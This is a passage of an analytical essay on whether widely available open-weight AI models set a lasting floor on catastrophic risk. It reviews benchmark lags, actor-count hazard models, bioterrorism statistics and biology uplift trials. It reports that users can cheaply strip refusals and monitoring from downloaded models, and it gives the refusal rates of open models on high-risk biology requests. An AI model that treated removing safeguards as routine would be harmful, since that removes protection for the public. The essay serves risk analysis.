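Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first prominent candidate. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and, as TechInformed reported, later released its weights. AISI tested the model before that release together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body with a similar role. In "The Last Ones", UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these averages:

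| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the one success shows only that K3 can attack small, poorly defended systems once someone has given it access.

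The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview in a separate run earlier that month. The two runs may differ in detail (GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier one), but K3 was probably still well short of those two April models.

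In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model on Epoch's index of hacking skills. Its score matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was already in use by August, so it matches the closed models of about February if the lag is counted from its release, or those of March or April if it is counted from October. The evidence that open models have reached the April level in hacking is therefore weak.

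### Public tests and private tests

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. To combine the results, it gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that model i solves task j with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with models only two months older. CAISI calculated the ability scores that best fit all its test results, giving each field equal weight. On its scale, a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability.

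CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them use questions that developers cannot look up. The lag was far from uniform:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
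| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

In mathematics, V4 Pro was at or near the frontier. In the last three rows of the table, it was far behind Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months earlier. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro. Based on CAISI's ability scores, its odds of solving a given task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

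CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 has a similar pattern. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The lag of each model varies a great deal from test to test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that the developer reported | About 2 months | 2 months or less |
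| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | More than 7 months | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, all fields together | About 8 months | About 6 months |

An informal 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared public tests with private ones. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 matched in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Recent lags were roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

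The likely explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily on material that resembles the public tests. The lag measured on private tests might also be too long. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, so that the developers don't see the questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. Some private questions may also have leaked to the developers of closed models. Faulty hosting probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond before it reported a lag of eight months.

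### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025, while Epoch's index and the informal analysis suggest a slightly longer one. These sources cover different skills and periods, and a single release can move an average by a month or more, so there is no clear trend.

The latest estimates also differ. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had reported a projection that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, because the US had restricted their developers' access to rented chips and American companies had made distillation harder. It also reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on a general index by the company Artificial Analysis,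 while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

Open models can be only a short time behind the frontier and still score much lower on capability. If the frontier has just jumped, an open model can match the leading models of three months ago and still be much less capable than today's.

### What equal scores leave out

Two models with the same benchmark score can differ a lot in practical use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1, even though its release marked the smallest benchmark gap between open models and the frontier. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue, although the benchmark gap was larger by then. They also argue that a fixed set of benchmarks gives a misleading history of the gap, because old tests are too easy to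 separate new models and new tests are too hard for old ones.

The lag also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at front-end coding, including web page design, in the rankings of the evaluator Arena. A week later, AISI and CAISI found it far behind at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For the floor argument, the average lag is therefore a poor guide to the lag in any one dangerous skill.

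Most of these studies date a capability from the public release of a closed model. As Epoch notes, companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves, so the capability may have existed for longer. Even after a release, the company's safeguards can block dangerous requests. AISI and CAISI switched off some of these safeguards to test the American models, but ordinary customers cannot do this. For someone with a harmful purpose, an open model could therefore be the first practical source of an ability that a closed model has had for months.

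### What it takes to run an open model

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 of them. They would fill ten H200s, which are data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each. CAISI rented data-centre chips of this class to run the smaller GLM-5.2.

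Renting lowers the hardware barrier. A user can rent such a server by the hour or pay a company that already hosts the model, which is how a long hacking run can cost $1.19. In both cases, the supplier could notice abuse and cut off access. A user who wants to avoid such a supplier must buy the hardware or settle for a smaller model.

Smaller models lag further behind, but not by much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, could run models with at most about 33 billion parameters that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it led the field nearly eight months before. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may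 be longer. The finding is also more than a year old, and it does not show that a home computer can match the much larger models of 2026.

Even the long estimates of the lag are short compared with the decades over which a declining risk ceiling is supposed to work. In the earlier illustration with a constant hazard of 0.05% a year, a lag of ten months instead of four would postpone the hazard by half a year and reduce cumulative risk by only 0.025 percentage points. The extra six months would matter much more to defenders, who would have two and a half times as long to prepare.

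## How could many actors add up to a steady annual risk?

The third premise of the floor argument is that some holders of a dangerous capability will use it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, quantifies this risk. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, is mainly concerned with engineered pandemics. He expects narrow software, which greatly outperforms humans at a few tasks but has no general intelligence, to make many more people able to cause one. His model, first published in a paper on the lifetime of civilizations, uses only the number of people who could end civilization and the chance that each does so in a given year.

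### The basic model

Suppose E people can end civilization, and each has an independent probability P of doing so in any year. The chance that one of them does not is 1 − P, so the chance that none of the E people does is (1 − P) to the power E. The chance of surviving y such years is

$$S(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

Setting this to one half gives the median lifetime of the civilization:

$$y_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{E \ln(1-P)} \approx \frac{0.7}{EP}$$

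The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is very close to −P when P is small. The model therefore has a constant hazard of about EP a year, which depends only on the product of E and P. A hundred people, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, pose about the same risk as a million people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance.

To estimate E, Sotos counts researchers with advanced knowledge of genetics. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles that had "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He has no comparable data for P and mostly uses one in a million, which he thinks is probably too low. The table gives some of his results and two illustrative rows that apply his formula to other values.

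| Capable actors | Yearly chance for each | Annual hazard | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 231 years |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 3% | 23 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | 18% | 3.8 years |
| 180,000 (illustrative) | 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 24 (illustrative) | 1 in a million | 0.0024% | 29,000 years |

Cooper's *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) had already argued that every species advanced enough for space travel will almost immediately destroy itself, when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone. Cooper offers this to explain why we have no evidence of alien civilizations. In Sotos's model, any constant hazard above zero makes a civilization's end certain eventually, but the hazard must be large for the end to come quickly. For a median lifetime of ten years, EP has to be about 7% a year.

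Sotos concludes that a superintelligent AI would matter little, because it would be just one more actor able to end civilization. One more such actor shortens the median lifetime by 28 days if there are already 3,000, and by less than seven hours if there are already 30,000. But the second reduction is smaller only because the lifetime is already shorter with 30,000 actors. The extra actor adds the same P to the annual hazard in both cases, so it uses up the same amount of a risk budget.

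The conclusion also depends on how dangerous the AI is. Sotos considers an AI with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, the same risk as 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. He dismisses this case because he thinks a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more likely than software that would try to kill everyone. But in a world with only 3,000 such people, adding the AI would cut civilization's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

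### Who belongs in the count?

Sotos considers the possibility that ending civilization would take not only knowledge of genetics but also a great deal of money to hire staff and buy equipment. If the cost were $1 billion, 2,755 people and families could have paid it when he wrote. At $10 billion the number was 228, and at $50 billion it was about two dozen. E can therefore change by a factor of several thousand depending on whether knowledge or money is the limiting factor.

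Montague (2023) argues that developing a biological agent with very serious consequences takes a research and development programme with a large footprint, which intelligence agencies can look for. If that is right, E is closer to the number of such programmes than to the 180,000 trained researchers. The argument is based on what an attack requires today, and would be weaker if better tools made the programme smaller.

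Montague was replying to *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which asked whether the many people with few resources or the few actors with large resources pose the greater biological risk. In the paper's model, an attacker must succeed at every step of a chain. The chance of success at each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve, and power follows a *power law*, so weak actors are far more common than strong ones. Montague takes the paper to say that weak actors as a class make up most of the danger, but its result depends on the length of the chain. If a release occurs, the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

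A simplified example shows why. Suppose one government programme has a 90% chance of success at each step, while 1,000 amateurs have a 30% chance each. If all of them try, the expected number of successes is:

| Steps in the chain | Government programme | 1,000 amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 27 |

Removing seven of the ten steps roughly doubles the programme's chance of success but multiplies the amateurs' chance by more than 4,000. Technology that removes steps therefore matters much more for weak actors than for strong ones. But if one step remains almost impossible for an amateur, they will almost certainly still fail, however easy the other steps become.

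### Independence, constant risk and learning

The formula multiplies together each actor's chance of not striking, which is correct only if the actors act independently. Suppose 100 actors each have a 1% chance of striking in a given year. If they decide separately, the chance of at least one strike that year is 63%, but if they always act together, it is only 1%. Both cases average one strike a year, but in the second, all 100 actors strike in the same year, about once a century on average.

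The need for teamwork has a similar effect. If ending civilization takes ten researchers, the 180,000 form at most 18,000 separate teams. With an annual chance of 1 in 10 million per team, civilization's median lifetime is about 385 years instead of 39. So EP overstates the hazard when people must cooperate or when the same events provoke many of them at once.

Sotos also holds P constant, although P combines several things that can change. A war could give more people a motive, and a vaccine could make an attack less likely to succeed. If such changes push P up in some decades and down in others, the formula still works with an average value of P. But if P keeps falling quickly enough, cumulative risk is finite and there is no floor.

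Near misses are one reason to expect P to fall. Most attacks fail or cause limited harm, and governments respond. The model leaves out these warnings because each actor in it either ends civilization or does nothing. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each failure leads to reforms that cut the next attempt's chance by a tenth. The chances are then 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, which add up to 10%, and the probability that any attempt ever succeeds is at most about 9.5%, however many people try.

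Attackers can learn from failures too. If their improvements cancel out the reforms, every attempt again has a 1% chance and a catastrophe is certain in the end. Defenders also learn only from attempts they notice, and an attacker who gives up quietly may leave no trace.

### Differences between actors and uncertainty about all of them

Real people differ enormously in how likely they are to attack. Sotos claimed in his earlier paper that variation in P lowers the chance of survival, which is true of variation between actors. If two actors each have a 10% chance of attacking, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If one has a 20% chance and the other has none, the average is still 10%, but the chance of survival falls to 80%.

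In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos shows that as long as no actor has a P above about 0.1, the total hazard depends almost entirely on the sum of the actors' chances, so someone three times as dangerous counts as three people. A pool of 180,000 researchers with a chance of 1 in 10 million each has almost the same hazard as a pool in which 18 people have a chance of 1 in 1,000 and the rest have none. Finding and stopping those 18 people would remove the second pool's whole hazard, but no small group in the first pool is worth singling out.

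Uncertainty about a P that all the actors share has the opposite effect and raises the expected chance of survival. This follows from *Jensen's inequality*, because the survival curve (1 − P)^(Ey) falls steeply at first and then flattens out as P increases. A value of P below the average therefore raises the chance of survival more than a value equally far above it lowers it.

Suppose there are 180,000 actors and their shared P is equally likely to be 1 in 100 million or 19 in 100 million. The average P is 1 in 10 million, as in the 39-year case above, but nobody knows whether the actual hazard is 0.18% or 3.42% a year.

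| Years | Survival if P is known to be 1 in 10 million | Expected survival if P is uncertain | Estimated annual hazard if civilization has survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.80% |
| 20 | 70% | 73% | 1.29% |
| 50 | 41% | 55% | 0.72% |
| 100 | 17% | 43% | 0.30% |

The estimated risk therefore depends on whether uncertainty about the dangers is separate or shared. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) considers N independent threats and, for each one, treats every survival rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average rate is one half per threat, so the chance of surviving all of them is 2 to the power −N, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten threats. If the ten threats instead shared a single unknown survival rate, the chance would be 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 11. Both results come from prior assumptions rather than evidence about any actual threat, so they cannot be used to estimate the floor.

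### What can be learned from years without a catastrophe?

The estimate in the table's last column falls while the hazard stays the same, as in the first section's example of a civilization that does not know its own risk. After 100 years without a catastrophe, the probability that the true annual hazard is 0.18% has risen from 50% to 96%. But if the true hazard is 3.42%, the next year is still as dangerous as the first.

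Quiet years can rule out large hazards. Sotos's 180,000 actors with a chance of one in a million each would have had only about a 14% chance of getting through the eleven years after 2015 without ending civilization. With a chance of 1 in 10 million each, it would have been 82%. Survival so far therefore favours the lower value by about six to one. (This reasoning is less secure for extinction than for other catastrophes, because nobody would be left to observe the alternative.)

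A small floor is almost impossible to distinguish from zero in such a record. If n years pass without an event, we can rule out an annual hazard above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, so fifty such years rule out a hazard above about 6%. Ruling out the 0.05% hazard from the earlier illustration would take about 6,000 years without an event. A hazard that small has a 97.5% chance of producing no event in fifty years.

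The physicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how much longer something will last using only its age. If there is nothing special about when we observe it, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of its lifetime, which means its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Gott (1993) applied this to the journal *Nature*, which had existed for 123 years, and predicted that it would continue for between 3.15 and 4,800 more. The same calculation for the four years since the release of ChatGPT gives between five weeks and 156 more years without a catastrophe, which is too wide a range to guide policy.

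All these inferences assume that the hazard is constant, but the worry about diffusion is that it rises. Years without a catastrophe while only a few people had a capability are evidence about the hazard at that time, but weak evidence about the hazard after a million people have downloaded it.

### Capable actors, attempts and successes

P combines the chance that someone attacks with the chance that the attack becomes a catastrophe. Separating them gives a hazard with three factors:

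$$h = E \times r \times q$$

Here E is the number of capable actors, r is the number of attempts per actor per year, and q is the chance that an attempt becomes a catastrophe. Sotos's P is r times q. E times r is the total number of attempts per year, for which there is at least some evidence.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites counts of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 other biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. Each amounts to about one a year, and other estimates range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. *Going Viral*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, uses a database that contained 107 bioterrorist incidents as of 2017. These counts include many hoaxes and threats. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents, only the anthrax letters of 2001 were fatal, killing five people.

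With one attempt a year, the 39-year median would require about 1 attempt in 56 to end civilization. History suggests a far lower chance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier research on terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, which found that attacks become about three times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths. On that pattern, the probability that an attack kills more than x people is

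$$q(x) = x^{-0.5}$$

They apply it to an attack that kills more than 5 billion people and get about 1 in 70,000. At one attack a year, the median wait for such an event would be 49,000 years. The same formula gives much higher hazards for smaller catastrophes:

| Deaths | Chance per attack | Annual hazard at one attack a year | Time to use up a 2% risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 20 years |
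| More than 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 200 years |
| More than 5 billion | 1 in 70,000 | 0.0014% | 1,400 years |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this extrapolation naive, and it could be wrong in either direction. The formula describes attacks that kill at least one person, so applying it to every hoax and threat exaggerates the hazard. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie also warn that historical data leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. So far, groups that wanted to kill everyone, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have lacked the ability. The past therefore gives a value of q for incompetent attackers, not for the competent ones the floor argument is about.

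### A race between diffusion and defence

If the number of capable actors grows by a fraction g each year and each actor's attempt rate stays the same, the hazard declines only if q falls by more than g/(1 + g) a year. For 30% growth, that threshold is about 23%. The table assumes 30% growth and a starting hazard of 0.1%, the figure for an attack with more than a million deaths. All its rates are illustrative.

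| Annual fall in q | Change in hazard per year | Sum over the first 20 years | Sum over all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +17% | 13% | No limit |
| 20% | +4% | 3.0% | No limit |
| 23.1% | None | 2.0% | No limit |
| 30% | −9% | 0.94% | 1.1% |
| 40% | −22% | 0.45% | 0.45% |

Defences that get 20% better every year would look impressive to anyone who measured only the success rate of attacks, but they still improve too slowly to keep the total risk of all future years finite. With 30% annual improvement, that total is about 1.1%.

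But E cannot grow by 30% a year for very long. Starting from 180,000 people, it would exceed the world's population after about 41 years. Once E stops growing, any steady percentage fall in q would make the remaining risk finite. A lot of damage could still happen in those four decades, and AI systems that act on their own could add to the number of actors without being limited by population.

The number of attempts may also level off much sooner than the number of capable people. Most people who gain a dangerous ability don't want to use it. If a few thousand people want to cause a catastrophe, diffusion can raise the number of attempts only until all of them are capable. After that, E keeps growing but r falls in proportion.

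The history of biological weapons gives some support for this. *The Germy Paradox* asks why such weapons are so rare if they are as cheap and deadly as people fear. Few governments are known to have had programmes, and very few have had one since the 1970s, even though the life sciences have advanced enormously. Either the weapons are harder to make than they appear, which means E is small, or few of those who could make them want to, which means r is small. The difference matters for AI because better tools could quickly overcome a lack of ability but would do much less to create a motive.

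### A new dangerous capability every year

The calculations so far cover the spread of a single capability. Frontier developers keep creating new ones that will spread too, so the total hazard may never disappear, even if society eventually deals with each one.

Suppose that each year a newly spread capability adds a hazard a, and that defenders neutralize a share d of the existing hazard each year. The total hazard H then changes as follows:

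$$H_{t+1} = (1-d)H_t + a$$

H stops changing when the amount removed, dH, equals the amount added, a, so it settles at a/d. For example, if a is 0.01% and d is 20%, H settles at 0.05% a year, the same as the constant hazard in the first section's illustration.

| Year | Hazard left from the first year's capability | Total hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100% | 0.010% |
| 5 | 0.0041% | 0.034% |
| 10 | 0.0013% | 0.045% |
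| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.049% |
| Long run | 0 | 0.05% |

The annual risk from each capability halves about every three years and adds up to only 0.05% over all time. By year 20 the first capability is almost harmless, but newer ones have taken its place, so the total annual risk is nearly five times what it was in year 1. Someone who studied only one capability would see its risk fall steadily and might conclude that there was no floor.

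Faster defence lowers the long-run hazard but does not eliminate it. Doubling d to 40% halves it to 0.025%, and cumulative risk still grows without limit. A decline in the number or danger of new capabilities has a bigger effect. If a falls by a tenth each year, the additions total 0.1%, and dividing by the original d of 20% gives a cumulative risk of 0.5% over all time. It is unclear whether a will fall. Research might stop turning up new ways to cause a catastrophe, or each advance might make further ones possible.

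Frontier developers can influence this kind of hazard, so it is not strictly a floor. It persists because they keep creating capabilities that add to the danger. If they stopped, and the capabilities already on the way had finished spreading, the remaining 0.05% would shrink by a fifth each year and add up to only another 0.2%.

The model also assumes that defenders can eventually neutralize every part of the hazard. If instead 1% of each year's addition were permanent, such as risk from knowledge that has no countermeasure, this permanent risk would grow by 0.0001 percentage points a year without leveling off. It would take 500 years to reach 0.05%, but frontier developers could not remove it by showing restraint later.

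## Does access to an older model give someone the means to cause a catastrophe?

Cheap, widely held models put a floor under the hazard only if they give someone the means to cause a catastrophe. A model that does not increase the number of capable actors, their attempts or their chance of success adds nothing to the hazard, even if a billion people have a copy. If frontier models first reach a capability sufficient for a catastrophe in year T, and widely held models reach it L years later, this kind of floor begins in year T + L at the earliest.

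T depends on who has the model, because a trained virologist with a laboratory needs much less help than a novice with a laptop. Even when a model isn't sufficient, using it can increase a person's chance of completing a task. Researchers call this increase *uplift*.

### The record of GPT-4-level models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. People have been able to download roughly equally capable models since mid-2024, and by the summer of 2025 a gaming graphics card could run better ones. No one is known to have used such a model to cause a catastrophe.

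The record is too short to show much by itself. Even at an intolerable hazard of 10% a year, there was a 78% chance of two and a half years without a catastrophe. Early tests of models like GPT-4 found little uplift, which is a better reason to think GPT-4 doesn't give someone the means to cause one. The absence of catastrophes is consistent with that finding, but also with a lack of people who wanted to try.

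It also provides little evidence about the models of 2026, which can do things that GPT-4 could not. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first beat biologists with PhDs on its open-ended questions in early 2024, and first wrote feasible instructions for certain difficult laboratory procedures late that year. By 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment.

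### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers such questions well may still not help a beginner in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone in a laboratory, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

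The five tasks together resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they chose afterwards. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have given no uplift, and it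 probably didn't triple the chance of success.

The AI group's partial progress suggests some benefit from the models. The group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text.

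Uplift does not necessarily multiply from task to task. Three tasks with an uplift of 1.42 each would give 2.9 if it did, but the pooled model's estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32. The gains differ between tasks, and people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

In the earlier extrapolation from past terrorism, attacks with more than a million deaths used up a 2% risk budget in 20 years. If AI made every attack 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the budget would last 14 years. At 2.62 times, it would last less than eight. These figures are only an illustration, because the trial did not cover a whole attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project.

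### Novices with a plan to write

AI has helped people more in studies that take place on paper or on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. (An increase in odds is not the same as an increase in probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54%.)

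A separate study gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, this suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies, including two from 2024 that found no significant uplift and a later one that found a 2.5-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4. The studies used different tasks, so better models may not fully explain the increase.

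A small trial of open-weight models had less alarming results. Before Reflection AI released its open model Beam, it gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of zero for nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users. But one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

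Reflection AI's trial cannot support its firm conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. It had no group without AI, so it could not measure how much the models add to what novices can do with the internet alone, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It was also too small to show how often rare successes occur. Even if all ten users of a model had failed completely, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. When a very large number of people can use a model, the few who get furthest matter more than the typical user.

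| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Writing a protocol | 4.7 times the odds with AI |
| Study of computer tasks | 57 novices | Digital analysis | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices | Planning a reconstruction | 17 scored zero; no group without AI |

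The most important missing evidence is a laboratory trial of 2026 models. Reflection AI has begun such trials for its more capable models, but no results from any developer's 2026 models seem to be public. Trials with people who have some training would be especially useful. The review suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are far fewer of them than novices, but each is closer to being able to cause a catastrophe.

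### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic's 2026 assessments give more cause for concern than the laboratory trial. The company uses two thresholds. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

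In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it said this was hard to be sure of. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It expects that Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

The strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six teams, each with one biologist and one specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat every team that had one. Expert graders thought work of this kind would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

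When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. In the September assessment, Anthropic again treated the model as CB-1 and placed it below CB-2. Its biology experts gave the model a median uplift of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Chemistry ratings varied widely. Two experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

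These results do not contradict the laboratory trial. The models are a year newer, most of the testers had scientific training, and they produced plans instead of physical results. In a test of catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5, five teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least uplift in acquiring and producing an agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could not check in practice whether any of the biological designs would work.

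A company that assesses its own product has an interest in the result, and outsiders have questioned both the thresholds and the tests. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected when Anthropic raised the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping threat actors in general to replacing world-leading specialists. A model below CB-2 can therefore still be dangerous. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and commission independent risk assessments.

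CB-1 is the more important threshold for a hazard floor, because far more people have basic technical training than belong to a well-funded weapons team. Anthropic considers the remaining risk from its CB-1 models not negligible but low, partly because classifiers block dangerous requests and security measures protect the weights. Open models have no equivalent protection once someone has downloaded them. The UK AI Security Institute explains that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring system. Many users would not need to remove the refusals, since ten of the 13 open models that Reflection AI tested refused 36% or less of a set of high-risk biology requests.

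The open models already have much of the relevant knowledge. All 13 scored between 48% and 61% on a test of laboratory methods for dangerous human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. If Anthropic was right to treat its models as CB-1, open models may reach the same level within months of the closed ones, or may have done so already. But Anthropic applies the label as a precaution when it cannot rule the capability out, so the label is not proof that anyone with basic training could succeed. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain.

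### Materials, skill, organisation and intent

Knowledge is only one of the things an attacker needs. An attacker must also want to cause a catastrophe, get materials and equipment, do the practical work, and keep the project going without being caught.

Better knowledge can only raise a group's chance of success so far, because the group also needs materials, practical skill and organisation. Suppose it has a 10% chance of getting each of these four things right, and the chances are independent. It then succeeds one time in 10,000. An AI model that supplied perfect knowledge would raise this to one in 1,000. In general, if a step has a success rate of p, improving that step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p.

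Aum Shinrikyo shows how much these other requirements matter, even for a group with money, trained scientists and leaders who want mass death. In the early 1990s, the cult had all three, as well as property and thousands of members. It tried to use biological weapons, failed, and turned to a chemical weapon. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, far less harm than its leaders wanted.

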